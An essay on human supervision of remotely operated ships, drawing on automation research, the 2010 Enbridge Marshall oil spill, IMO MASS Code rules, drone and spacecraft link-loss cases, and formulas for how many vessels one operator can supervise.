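Knowledge of the plant fades in a similar way, because people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have it. Shipping could face the same problem. OMS Group's first remote pilots are master mariners, but their successors may spend much less time at sea. IMO allows governments to count remote operating experience as sea service when centre staff renew their certificates.

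Operators also need time to form a picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to act the moment the automation fails has not had time to do this.

Bainbridge cited laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm to alert them to problems, but somebody still has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

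Automation can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it. Suppose a ship's steering gear slowly fails and the autopilot applies more and more rudder to hold the course. The ship stays on course on the chart until the rudder can turn no further. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor unusual changes in what they control, and that they fail obviously.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training should teach general ways of solving problems. The most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice at work. That spending would reduce the savings on crew that a shipowner hopes to make through remote operation.

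### Drone operators with too little to do

Bainbridge relied on other people's studies, and the half-hour limit came from laboratory tasks much duller than most real jobs. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, tested whether attention also declines when people have several things to do. They asked 131 psychology students to supervise four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of the two main tasks, the students checked whether the software had correctly marked the enemy tanks in pictures. In the easier task, they counted green diamonds on a map. The software recommended an answer each time, and it was right 60 per cent of the time for one group and about 87 per cent for the other.

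With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held up for about 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. With the better software, the decline was shorter and smaller. Accuracy held up better on the diamond task. The late recovery may have happened because the students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, a cue that a ship's operator on an ocean passage lacks.

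On the tank task, the students relied on the software less as time went on, even when it was usually right. The researchers had expected tiredness to make them rely on it more. Wohleber et al. suggest that the students saw checking the software's advice as one more task and stopped doing it to save effort. The participants were not trained drone crews, so the 45 minutes is not necessarily a safe length for a watch. But the experiment shows that varied work can delay the decline without preventing it.

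*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of much sparser work, in which participants spent four hours supervising simulated drones that needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News, there were four drones, and participants created search tasks for them. On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the time.

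Some participants performed well despite being distracted. The best participant paid attention for most of the session, but the second best scored only 1 per cent lower while distracted for almost a third of it. This participant switched regularly between the drones and other things, and looked back often enough to help when needed. Four of the top five performers were distracted for more than a third of the time.

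This is encouraging for a centre that wants to let operators read or talk during a quiet watch. However, the drones needed help at least every half hour, which gave participants a rhythm for checking them. On an ocean crossing, a serious problem might arise once in several months, so operators could not time their checks in the same way.

Artificial prompts might also counter boredom. *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, 2012) tested this by giving each participant two four-hour sessions, one with alerts and one without. The results suggested that alerts could help people who were distracted for much of the time but might not suit those who could concentrate for long periods. A centre that prompted everybody at the same rate could therefore annoy its most attentive operators for little benefit.

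### The Marshall pipeline spill

In July 2010, the pipeline company Enbridge took more than 17 hours to discover that a pipeline had burst near Marshall, Michigan, even though its alarms were working and staff were on duty to respond to them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated.

The pipeline, Line 6B, carried heavy crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Enbridge controlled it from Edmonton, in western Canada. Operators there ran the pumps and valves, supported by shift leads. An analyst assessed alarms from the leak-detection software, which compared expected flow and pressure with readings from the line.

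These alarms often had a harmless cause. If the pressure falls too low, some of the oil turns to vapour and leaves a bubble in the pipe, which controllers call column separation. The software then cannot account for all the oil, just as in a leak. Pumping in more oil should close the bubble and bring the pressure back, but if the pipe has burst, the extra oil runs out of the hole.

#### From the rupture to the night shift

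At 5:55 p.m. eastern time on Sunday 25 July, an operator began a planned ten-hour shutdown. At 5:58 the pipe split downstream of the Marshall pump station, along cracks that had grown from corrosion. The station shut itself down, and three alarms appeared almost at once, two for abnormal pressure and one for the station's shutdown. The operator had been about to stop the station anyway, and did not recognise that anything had broken.

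By 6:03 the leak-detection software had raised its alarm for the largest kind of leak. The analyst concluded that column separation had caused it. The alarm soon cleared, as such alarms do once the oil stops flowing. The operator had 29 years of experience but was requalifying after six months away, under a mentor with 30 years. Both stopped worrying when the alarm cleared, although the pressure at Marshall remained at zero.

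The night shift took over between 8:00 and 8:30 p.m. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information but did not require a written record. The new operator heard about the planned restart but not about the alarms. One of the new shift leads heard about neither.

At 9:25 p.m. a resident told the emergency services about a very strong smell of natural gas or crude oil. Firefighters searched for a gas leak, found nothing and left without calling Enbridge.

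#### Two restarts

The night operator started the line at 4:04 a.m., and a leak alarm appeared eight minutes later. The night analyst, who had 20 years' experience as an operator, also blamed column separation. The analyst then realised that the software had the wrong settings for a pump station that Enbridge had closed for an inspection, which gave everyone another reason to distrust the alarms.

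Enbridge's rules required the operator to shut down the line if column separation lasted more than ten minutes. After ten minutes, the pressure beyond Marshall was still almost zero. A shift lead used a draft procedure that allowed extra time to fill a drained pipe, and estimated that filling it would take about 20 minutes. The operator told a colleague at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking". The operator was pumping in oil at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but Sarnia had received only about 71,000 gallons in all. At 5:03 the shift lead ordered a stop.

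At 6:35 a shift lead telephoned the supervisor on call, with the analyst on the line. The analyst said the alarm was false because the software was unreliable during column separation. The supervisor thought the cause could be a leak or column separation, and chose to try starting the line again. The operator restarted it at 7:20 and stopped it at 7:52, after more alarms and almost no pressure. The operator told Sarnia, "Something about this feels wrong."

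The operator on the next shift questioned the missing oil and found the previous evening's sudden pressure drop in the data. A shift lead then asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager thought this unnecessary because in such fine weather somebody would have noticed a rupture and phoned. The manager was also willing to have the line restarted. At 11:17 a.m. a gas company worker called to report oil in a creek, and Enbridge closed the valves around the break a minute later.

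About 843,000 gallons (3.2 million litres) had escaped. Enbridge had pumped 81 per cent of it into the broken pipe during the two restarts. Nobody died, but about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and the clean-up had cost more than 767 million dollars by the time of the NTSB's report.

#### Why nobody called it a leak

The analysts and operators each had reason to think that the other group would rule out a leak. The control room's procedures led operators to expect the analyst to declare an alarm valid or false. The analysts' instructions were only to report that the software was unreliable during column separation, and to leave the decision to start the line to the operator. The night analyst later told investigators that it was the operator's job to look at the pressures and decide whether there was a leak. But that night everyone, including the supervisor,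 treated the analyst's opinion as the answer.

The staff could have tested that opinion. The land around Marshall is fairly flat, and column separation is most common at high points. Since July 2009 the control centre had recorded only three such alarms on Line 6B, none of them near Marshall. Enbridge's procedures also called for an immediate shutdown if three or more signs of a leak appeared together. But few of the staff had experienced a rupture, while column separation was routine. The simulator they used to practise handling leaks also did not include the leak-detection alarms.

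Enbridge had adopted the ten-minute limit after a spill in Minnesota in 1991, when controllers in Edmonton also blamed column separation and pumped oil into a broken pipe for more than an hour. By 2010, according to one operator, staff had become used to exceeding it. Canada's pipeline regulator, the National Energy Board, noted that staff had not followed approved procedures.

A ship's operator could make the same mistake with a position alarm. If most of these alarms come from brief faults in satellite reception, the operator will tend to blame reception even when the ship is drifting towards a shoal. The procedure should therefore make the operator rule out the dangerous explanation first, for example by comparing the position with a radar range to the coast. If nobody has made this check within a set time, the ship should slow down, because at sea there may be no passer-by to telephone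 the centre.

### US rules for pipeline control rooms

US federal rules on managing pipeline control rooms already existed when Line 6B broke. They cover fatigue, alarm reviews and what controllers must tell each other at a shift change. The fatigue rules dated from November 2009, but companies had until August 2011 to write procedures and until February 2012 to put them into practice.

Companies have to give controllers enough time off duty for eight hours of continuous sleep. Enbridge's controllers worked 12-hour shifts, typically three days followed by two nights or two days followed by three nights, with at least 24 hours off when they changed between days and nights. The company limited emergency cover to seven 12-hour shifts in a row. The NTSB could not establish how much the staff had slept before the accident, so it is unclear whether tiredness contributed.

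Industry guidance on leak detection warned that too many alarms damage trust in the system and can make people complacent. It advised companies to review past alarms if there were too many, and staff to judge each new alarm separately, without assuming the usual cause. Enbridge's analysts knew the usual cause well and habitually assumed it.

Regulators required operators to requalify regularly, but not the analysts, shift leads or supervisors who influenced their decisions. The NTSB recommended extending the requirement to everyone involved in those decisions. It also wanted federal rules on team training, because Enbridge had trained its operators individually and never together with the analysts. In shipping, the US Coast Guard already requires licensed officers on international voyages to train in bridge teamwork, and IMO applies the same principles to watches in a remote centre. Training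 for a remote centre would have to include any engineer or software specialist whose opinion an operator is likely to accept.

### What the MASS Code requires of alerts

IMO wants one alert for each situation that needs attention, if practicable. An alert must give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose what to do. A sound should lead the operator to the screen for the function concerned, so a collision warning should appear where the operator can deal with collisions. Enbridge's main control system used the same sound for every alarm, however urgent.

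Combining alerts can hide evidence, though. At Marshall, one rupture set off pressure alarms, a station alarm and leak alarms, and Enbridge's rule treated several signs together as evidence of a leak. If software merges such signs into one message that gives the wrong cause, the operator can no longer see the evidence against that cause. A combined alert for a ship should therefore list the separate readings behind it.

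If one workstation displays alerts from several ships, it must sort them by ship, and its operator must be able to pass the alerts for selected ships to another workstation. This lets one person concentrate on a ship in trouble while a colleague looks after the others. Others may see an alert, but only the person in charge of the task should be able to handle it, and only at their own workstation. Any abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm.

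The master must receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. In MUNIN's simulator trial, an operator called the captain late, and this rule would at least have given the captain an earlier signal. It works less well for a master with many ships, who may receive so many alerts that they barely notice another. For fires, IMO adds that a second alarm must sound automatically at the control stations and throughout the ship if nobody acknowledges the first. A centre could also use a second alarm for a predicted collision, and send it to a different person if nobody acknowledges the first.

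### Noticing a deviation and taking over

Under MUNIN's hourly routine, an operator who had just checked a ship would not look at it again for 50 minutes. A ship travelling at 12 knots that began to leave its route just after a check would cover 10 nautical miles before the next one. The operator therefore depends on alarms to notice a deviation.

The IMO requires automated systems to detect whether they are within their design limits, and its listed reasons for an alert include a critical system being about to exceed those limits. The navigation system must also alert the master if conditions call for a departure from the voyage plan. These rules only cover problems that the system can recognise. If the system has a false position, the ship may appear to be exactly on its planned route while sailing somewhere else. Only a comparison with an independent source, such as radar or a camera,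 would reveal the error.

After an alert, the operator must be able to take control immediately, by means that are simple to use and independent of the automation. IMO gives no figure for the "ample time" that operators must have before they assume responsibility. The omission matters because understanding the situation takes much longer than the second needed to press a button.

The plant operators Bainbridge described needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for their process. Two ships approaching head-on may be only ten minutes apart at the distance where MUNIN's designers hoped an operator could still step in. The comparison is rough, because a navigator dealing with one crossing ship needs to know less than someone taking over a whole plant. But a ship in a busy strait may have ten others around it. Owners should use a simulator to measure how long operators need to understand each kind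 of situation, and set the alert to give more time than the slowest competent operator needs.

They should run those tests late in a watch. An operator who starts a simulator session expecting an emergency is in a different state from one who has seen nothing unusual for three hours. IMO says watch duties should maintain attentiveness but doesn't say how. Familiar remedies include short periods of direct control in open water, varied tasks and agreed times to look away.

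IMO's requirement for time to build situational awareness also applies at a change of watch. A written record of recent alarms, including those that have cleared, would help. The night shift at Enbridge had no such record.

### Displays that show what the automation intends

A remote operator could catch mistakes more easily if the ship displayed its plans. If the screen shows that the ship will turn to starboard in two minutes to give way, the operator can object beforehand or notice if the turn does not happen. Researchers call this automation transparency.

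*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies relevant to autonomous ships, published between 2015 and March 2025. It found that unsafe actions by operators were concentrated in handovers and emergencies. It recommends showing collision risk directly on the chart, together with the collision rule the ship is applying. It also proposes a system that estimates the operator's mental state and adjusts what it explains and when, to avoid overloading a busy operator.

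Zhang and colleagues intend this system to reduce mental effort and make takeovers safer and quicker. Their proposal is built from other people's research and does not show that operators who use the system take over sooner. The review's evaluation methods include trust questionnaires and measurements of brain activity, but these cannot show this on their own. A direct test would record how many operators stop a wrong manoeuvre in time when the automation announces it after several quiet hours.

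On-screen explanations may have mixed results. Bainbridge thought that operators would not watch a screen for failures that hardly ever happened. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. The students who supervised simulated drones paid less attention to the software's advice as they tired. Reading explanations also adds work. An explanation will probably help most if it is short, appears before the ship acts and describes the manoeuvre in a navigator's terms.

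## When the link fails: what the distant machine does by itself

Alarms and displays help an operator only while the link works. Every link fails sometimes, and the distant machine then has to reach a safe condition on its own. An oil platform closes its wells, a drone flies a route stored in advance, and a spacecraft shuts down non-essential systems and waits for instructions. A ship has a harder task, because an action that is safe in the open sea can be dangerous close to a coast.

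### Delay, bandwidth and outages

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a 1,000-kilometre cable delays a signal by only 5 milliseconds each way. Low-orbit satellites, a few hundred kilometres up, add little more. A Reaper's signals take a quarter of a second each way, a delay typical of geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Mars is 55 to 400 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes 3 to 22 minutes each way.

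The table gives typical figures. The round trips leave out the time needed to process video, which can add several tenths of a second.

| Link | Round trip | Capacity | Control it allows | Distance a ship at 12 knots covers in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre, 1,000 km | 10 milliseconds | Gigabits a second | Direct | 6 centimetres |
| Low-orbit satellite | 50 milliseconds | Tens of megabits a second | Direct | 30 centimetres |
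| Geostationary satellite | 0.6 seconds | A few megabits a second | Supervisory, or direct with plenty of room | 4 metres |
| Mars | 6 to 45 minutes | A few kilobits a second at most straight to Earth, about 2 megabits through an orbiter | Plans sent in advance | 2 to 17 kilometres |

Low-orbit satellites have removed much of the delay that shaped earlier remote operations. General Atomics (2023), which makes the Reaper, tested such a link on one of its drones and reported that it significantly reduced latency and could serve all phases of flight, but gave no figures. For a ship, even the geostationary delay matters mainly near a quay, because the 4 metres the ship travels in that time are negligible in open water.

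Bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries each second, is a more common limit. One high-definition camera needs several megabits a second, while a ship's position, speed and main engine readings need only a few kilobits. If bandwidth drops, an operator can lose all video and still know where the ship is. The operator then can't control the ship directly but can still send it a new course.

Ships usually rent satellite capacity from commercial companies, as the US Air Force did for its drones' video. In *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR*, Baghal (2016) found that military planners could not be sure capacity was available until they tried to lease it. Commercial systems also had no protection against jamming. Capacity has grown a great deal since then, but jamming remains a problem, and shipowners cannot solve it by paying for more bandwidth.

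A complete outage is much worse than a delay. A ship at 12 knots covers 370 metres in a minute and one nautical mile in five minutes, so the owner has to decide how long the ship should wait before it treats the link as lost.

To detect a failed radio, the computer on NASA's Perseverance Mars rover restarts a counter each time it receives the radio's regular signal. On 30 October 2026 the signals stopped. After about 100 seconds, when 25 signals had failed to arrive, the computer switched to the backup radio and shut down non-essential systems, according to Discover's *Science on Mars Paused as NASA Investigates Mysterious Issue* (2026).

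A ship could count missing signals from its centre in the same way, but a 100-second delay matters more for a ship than for a rover. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 600 metres in 100 seconds, and the gap to a ship approaching head-on at the same speed shrinks by about 1.2 kilometres. A very short limit would make the ship react to every brief interruption. An owner could set a limit of several minutes for the open ocean and a few seconds for a strait.

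### Platforms: closing the wells

The greatest danger on a platform comes from the oil and gas that keep flowing from the reservoir, so its emergency shutdown system stops the flow. Hydraulic pressure holds the safety valves on each well open against springs. If the shutdown system releases the pressure, or a leak or power failure removes it, the springs close the valves. Another valve sits inside the well below the seabed, in case an accident destroys those above. The system can also send the gas left in the pipes to the flare, which burns it away from the rest of the platform.

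Detectors on the platform can start this sequence without help from shore, and the valves can close without a link or electricity. Losing the link shuts down Valemon, which usually has no one on board, but it does not have to shut down Ivar Aasen, where people on board can take over.

Shutdown is safe for a platform because it stands on the seabed and stays there without power. Closing the wells stops production, but the platform can remain shut down for days until somebody arrives. A ship that cuts its fuel and power starts to drift, so shutting down alone does not make it safe.

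### Drones: flying a stored route

A Predator drone cannot stop in the air, so it needs a plan for continuing the flight if it loses its link. It flies an emergency mission that its pilot has entered beforehand, as U.S. Air Force investigators explained after one disappeared in 2017. The route takes the aircraft back towards its base, where a launch and recovery crew can use a direct radio link.

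Air traffic controllers also need to know what the aircraft will do. FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, an instruction to controllers from the US aviation regulator, says that each lost-link plan should include the route, altitudes, communication procedures, points where the aircraft will circle, and places to end the flight deliberately if nobody can recover the aircraft. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a paper on lost links in controlled airspace, puts predictability first because controllers constantly look ahead for conflicts between aircraft. The stored route is safe only as long as the aircraft has fuel, the route is up to date, and controllers can keep other traffic away.

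#### A Predator with half a link

In March 2016 a crew in Nevada believed that their Predator was safely flying its emergency mission, but it was descending towards the ground. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2017) describes how the pilot's console froze and the link dropped at the same moment. The lost-link checklist required the crew to turn off the command signal first, but they couldn't do this from the frozen console, so they moved control to the sensor operator's console. The lever that had zoomed the camera now worked as the throttle, and it was in the idle position.

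The link returned for 5 to 7 seconds, long enough for the crew to see that the aircraft was on its emergency route. The satellite station then muted the signal, which would have kept the aircraft on that route. An instructor who had joined the crew asked the station to turn the signal back on. Commands began to reach the aircraft again, but no data came back. The Predator left its emergency route, turned to the heading set at the console and, with the throttle at idle, descended to maintain its speed.

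The investigators concluded that the crew had no clear indication that their commands were still getting through. The crew were also unsure who was in charge. The pilot thought the instructor had taken over the emergency, while the instructor thought the pilot was handling it.

A link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. A ship that still receives commands should therefore check that the operator is also receiving its data, for example by rejecting any command based on data more than a few seconds old. After entering a fallback state, the ship should stay there until an operator has checked the console's settings and deliberately taken back control.

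#### When the stored route fails

In January 2016, a memory fault in a Predator's flight computer probably also corrupted its emergency mission, and the aircraft flew towards a false waypoint and into the ground, according to U.S. Air Force investigators. A ship should therefore keep its fallback plan on a separate computer.

In February the link deteriorated without failing completely, so the emergency mission never started. The U.S. Air Force found that the pilot continued to steer by unreliable readings until the aircraft went into a spin. A poor link can be more dangerous than a lost one, and the ship's software needs a limit for poor link quality as well as for complete loss.

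The Predator that disappeared in September 2017 lost its link within a minute of a new crew sitting down. Neither radar controllers nor a nearby fighter could find it with certainty along its emergency route, and nobody found the wreckage. Accident reports leave out the flights on which the emergency mission worked, so these cases cannot show how often it fails.

### Spacecraft: safe mode

A spacecraft that detects a serious fault goes into safe mode. It shuts down non-essential systems, turns its solar panels towards the Sun and its antenna towards Earth, and waits for instructions, as Popular Science's *How ‘safe mode’ protects space telescopes like Hubble and TESS* explains. The best safe modes are simple, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *self aid in space*. The satellite drops its schedule and follows a few basic instructions. Some satellites turn off their computer, because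 software is sometimes the part most likely to go wrong.

Waiting is safe for most spacecraft because they coast without running an engine, have very little to collide with and get power from sunlight, so their engineers have time to think. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, is now so far away that a signal takes almost a day to reach it. In October 2026, antennas on Earth detected no signal from it during two scheduled contacts. The signal returned after 48 hours, before anyone had sent a command to fix the problem. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the spacecraft had switched to the backups by itself, according to NASA JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*. They were still investigating whether this explained the loss of signal.

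Safe mode depends on the spacecraft being able to point itself. NASA's MAVEN orbiter passed behind Mars in December 2025 with all its systems working normally, but Earth received no usable signal when it came out. Fragments of data that engineers later found in a recording showed that MAVEN was rotating 2.7 times a minute. CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026) reported that they sent commands without knowing whether the orbiter could receive them, and that it did not respond. Live Science's *'In an unrecoverable state'* (2026) reported that a review board had concluded that the rotation drained the batteries and cut off power to the communications system. NASA had not found the cause of the rotation when it ended the mission in June 2026.

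### The MASS Code: operational envelope, fallback state and contingency plan

A ship's operational envelope describes what the ship can do and within what limits. IMO wants it to cover the area of operation, the reach of the communication link there, traffic, weather and how work is divided between people and machines. Each automated or remotely operated system also has its own limits.

A ship that depends on its centre might have two satellite links. If one fails, the ship is in a degraded state but can continue, because it is still within its envelope. If the other fails too, the ship leaves its envelope and enters a fallback state planned in advance, such as holding its position. If the wind then becomes too strong for the engines, the ship can no longer maintain that state, and the owner's contingency plan takes effect. The plan might include warning the coastguard and sending a tug.

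The centre has to be able to start such a plan even when the only sign of trouble is lost contact with the ship. Its staff need the ship's last position, a prediction of where it will go, and the phone numbers of people who can help. This is one reason a ship's fallback behaviour should be as predictable as a drone's.

IMO also requires owners to plan how the ship enters, stays in and recovers from a fallback state, and to make these steps testable. The ship must notify its operators and any crew when it enters the state, and being in it must not create an intolerable risk. The risk assessment may require more than one independent fallback state to be available at any time. Independence matters because an engine failure would prevent the ship from either holding position or sailing to a safe area, while an anchor can hold it without an engine.

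#### Keeping the connection

The ship and its centre must keep enough communication capacity after any single failure. Two antennas on the same power supply would not meet this requirement, because one fault could stop both. The requirement does not cover a second failure. NASA's Mars Odyssey orbiter uses three spinning wheels to turn itself and launched with a spare. One wheel failed in 2012, and another stopped in November 2026, according to Discover. Without that second wheel, Odyssey would have to turn with its thrusters, which would shorten its life considerably.

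A ship could lose one of its two links early in an ocean crossing and arrive at a busy strait two weeks later with no backup. IMO lists the loss of a backup among the events that should raise an alert. The owner still has to decide whether the ship may enter the strait or must wait outside.

Owners must rank their data in advance so that the most important gets through when capacity falls. Commands and alarms would probably come first, followed by position and speed, with video last. The centre also has to monitor the connection against requirements set for each phase of the voyage. IMO gives no figures for latency, bandwidth or the length of an acceptable outage. Instead, each centre's certificate comes with a record of the performance the government has accepted for that ship.

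A compromised shore centre is a different problem, because an intruder may send commands over a working link. IMO requires a way to detect the breach early and a separate mechanism to cut off the centre's communications and control. The ship then enters a fallback state, unless another secure location, such as its own bridge, can take over. The centre may reconnect only after somebody has checked that it is secure.

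If the master works in the operations centre, cutting off the centre also cuts off the master, so a company needs to decide who may order this and who then takes command. Japan's mobile centre in a truck trailer could serve as the backup location if it does not share passwords or a network with the main centre.

### Which fallback state is safe for a ship?

The obvious choices for a ship that loses its link are to stop, hold position, anchor or sail to a safe area. The result of each depends on where the ship is, for example whether it is near a lee shore, a coast with the wind blowing onto it from the sea.

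| Fallback state | Open sea | Busy strait | Off a lee shore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Often safe in calm weather | Blocks traffic and drifts | Drifts towards the rocks |
| Hold position | Works while the engine does | Blocks traffic, but in a known place | Works until the wind is too strong |
| Anchor | Usually too deep | May block traffic or damage cables | May hold, or drag |
| Sail to a safe area | Good if navigation works | Good if the ship can avoid others by itself | Good if the engine works |

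In the open sea, a ship that has lost only its link has time and room to manoeuvre. Stopping works in calm weather, but in a storm a stopped ship may turn sideways to the waves and roll heavily enough to shift its cargo. Keeping the bow towards the waves at low speed is safer. Anchoring is rarely possible, because the chain must be several times as long as the water is deep. A large ship carries about 300 metres of chain on each anchor, and much of the ocean is thousands of metres deep.

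In a busy strait, stopping is dangerous. A 200-metre cargo ship at full speed may need 2 kilometres or more to stop, and the ships behind have to go round it. A 2-knot current would carry the stopped ship a nautical mile in half an hour, perhaps into the opposite lane. Anchoring could damage power cables or pipelines on the seabed. It may be safer to continue with the traffic at a steady speed to the next waiting area, but the ship then has to follow the traffic rules at sea without help from shore. If its collision avoidance system has also failed, continuing is unsafe too.

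A ship that stops 4 nautical miles off a lee shore and drifts towards it at 2 knots will run aground in two hours. It should head out to sea if its engine works. Otherwise, an anchor may be the only thing that can save it, and the ship has to drop it where the water is shallow enough but the shore is still some distance away.

IMO requires that a ship be able to drop its anchors "autonomously or remotely" during a fallback state. An owner who installed only a remote release could comply and still be unable to drop the anchor after losing the link. Governments should therefore ask for an automatic release on any ship that sails without a crew.

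The right choice thus depends on the place, the weather and which equipment still works, and it changes during the voyage. In March 2016, the Predator crew flew past their emergency waypoint because they had forgotten to update it, and the pilot's console froze as the pilot tried to correct this. To avoid relying on an operator's memory, a ship's voyage plan could list the fallback states for each stretch, and its computer could check regularly that at least one is still possible. If none is, the ship should turn back while it still has its link.

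### The US Navy's drone-boat accidents

A stopped vessel can endanger others, as tests of the US Navy's drone boats showed in May 2025. The Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically went into idle. They lay dead in the water, a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed boats ashore through the night until nine the next morning. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* quotes this account from *The Wall Street Journal*, which had seen a Navy report on the incident. The boats used Lattice, software from the defence company Anduril. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

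On 23 June, a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbour in California when the drone's engine started. The drone accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the drone had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

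In July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit its side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained and verified videos of the collision. According to The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025), the second boat approached at high speed.

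Reuters cited a person with direct knowledge who blamed both the June and July accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the outside software controlling them. The Navy and the boats' makers declined to comment. The events are well documented, but this explanation rests on one anonymous source and does not establish whether the second boat failed to detect the stalled one or detected it and did not turn.

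The stalled boat was safe only if the others were warned to avoid it. A ship in a fallback state should therefore signal to nearby vessels, by radio and with lights, that it cannot manoeuvre normally, without waiting for its operations centre to do so. A team running several vessels also needs a way to stop the others when one breaks down.

Preventing an accident like the one in June requires a different precaution, a switch that physically disconnects the engine before a tow. This would protect the crew of the towing boat whatever command the towed vessel receives. IMO requires safeguards against remote or automatic starting while authorised people on board are operating or servicing the machinery, but these would not clearly protect the towing boat's crew if no one is on board the towed vessel.

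The Navy has continued with the programme, and one of its medium-sized drone boats was on its first deployment by late October 2026, according to Seck (2026) in *US Navy wants more visible role for drone boats as one deploys*. Anyone navigating a merchant ship that meets such a boat at sea will need to know what the boat does when its link fails.

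## How many vehicles one operator can supervise

One operator can supervise several ships if each can keep itself safe for a while without help, and the business case for remote cargo ships depends on this. The number of vehicles or installations that one operator supervises at once is called the span of control. MUNIN assumed a span of six. Whether that is realistic depends on how often a ship needs attention, how long each problem takes and how often two ships need help at the same time.

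### The basic formula

Researchers on mobile robots worked out the arithmetic in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the fact that a robot's performance declines when its user ignores it. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to bring the performance back up. The number of vehicles one person can operate follows from the two:

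number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a ship can sail unattended for 27 minutes (its neglect time) and then needs 3 minutes of the operator's time. During those 27 minutes the operator can attend to nine other ships for 3 minutes each, so one operator can supervise 27 ÷ 3 + 1, or 10, ships. A ship under direct control has almost no neglect time, so the formula gives one ship per operator.

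Neglect time depends on the surroundings as well as on the machine. Olsen and Goodrich imagined a simple robot that travels in a straight line until it meets a rock or a tree, then stops and waits. It stops sooner where there are more obstacles. A ship that can sail alone for 27 minutes in the open ocean might manage only 3 minutes in a busy strait, and the formula gives two ships per operator instead of ten. A company therefore can't use one number for a whole voyage.

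Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that slowing a robot down also lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A cargo ship that always sailed slowly would lose too much time for this to be worthwhile. But an operator busy with one ship could have the others slow down for half an hour, so that they need attention later.

Better automation doesn't always let one operator supervise more vehicles. Olsen and Goodrich gave the example of a robot that can work alone for a long time but needs such elaborate instructions that writing them uses up the time saved. Similarly, a ship whose automation handles all the easy problems could need the operator only rarely, but each call would concern a hard problem that takes longer to solve.

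Neglect time and interaction time are difficult to measure, because an observer cannot tell whether an operator staring at a screen is thinking about a ship or daydreaming. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead measured how many robots people could operate and how long each robot stayed active, and calculated interaction effort from the results. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect time to judge how far a robot's autonomy and its controls free the user for other tasks. A shipping company could follow Olsen and Wood's method in a simulator by giving operators more ships than they can manage and counting how many are sailing properly at any moment.

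### Time to rebuild situational awareness

The formula assumes that operators notice at once when a vehicle needs them and immediately understand the situation. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), a study of unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs), or drones, drops this assumption and adds the time a drone spends waiting for its operator.

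A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, since people solve complicated problems one at a time. It may also wait because the operator has lost track of it and does not realise that anything is wrong, which can take from seconds to minutes. Cummings and Mitchell added both delays to the interaction time:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

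If the operator in the example needs 4 minutes to rebuild situational awareness before the 3 minutes of useful work, the result is 27 ÷ (3 + 4) + 1, or 4.9. Rounded down, that is four ships, compared with ten in the first calculation, which left out those 4 minutes.

The 4 minutes are a reasonable assumption. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, used expert knowledge to estimate how long an operator needs to take over an ocean-going merchant ship safely. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, reviewed the evidence on takeover times. On highly automated inland vessels, operators can be expected to need more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. For merchant ships, surveys suggest that a takeover takes minutes, and the operator may spend part of that time walking to the controls.

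Even four ships may be too many. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators performed markedly worse when they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. In the example, each ship takes up 7 minutes in every 34, so four ships keep the operator busy for 82 per cent of the time and three ships for 62 per cent. A 70 per cent limit would therefore allow only three. In the original calculation, each ship took up 3 minutes in every 30, so ten ships filled all of the operator's time and the same limit would have allowed seven.

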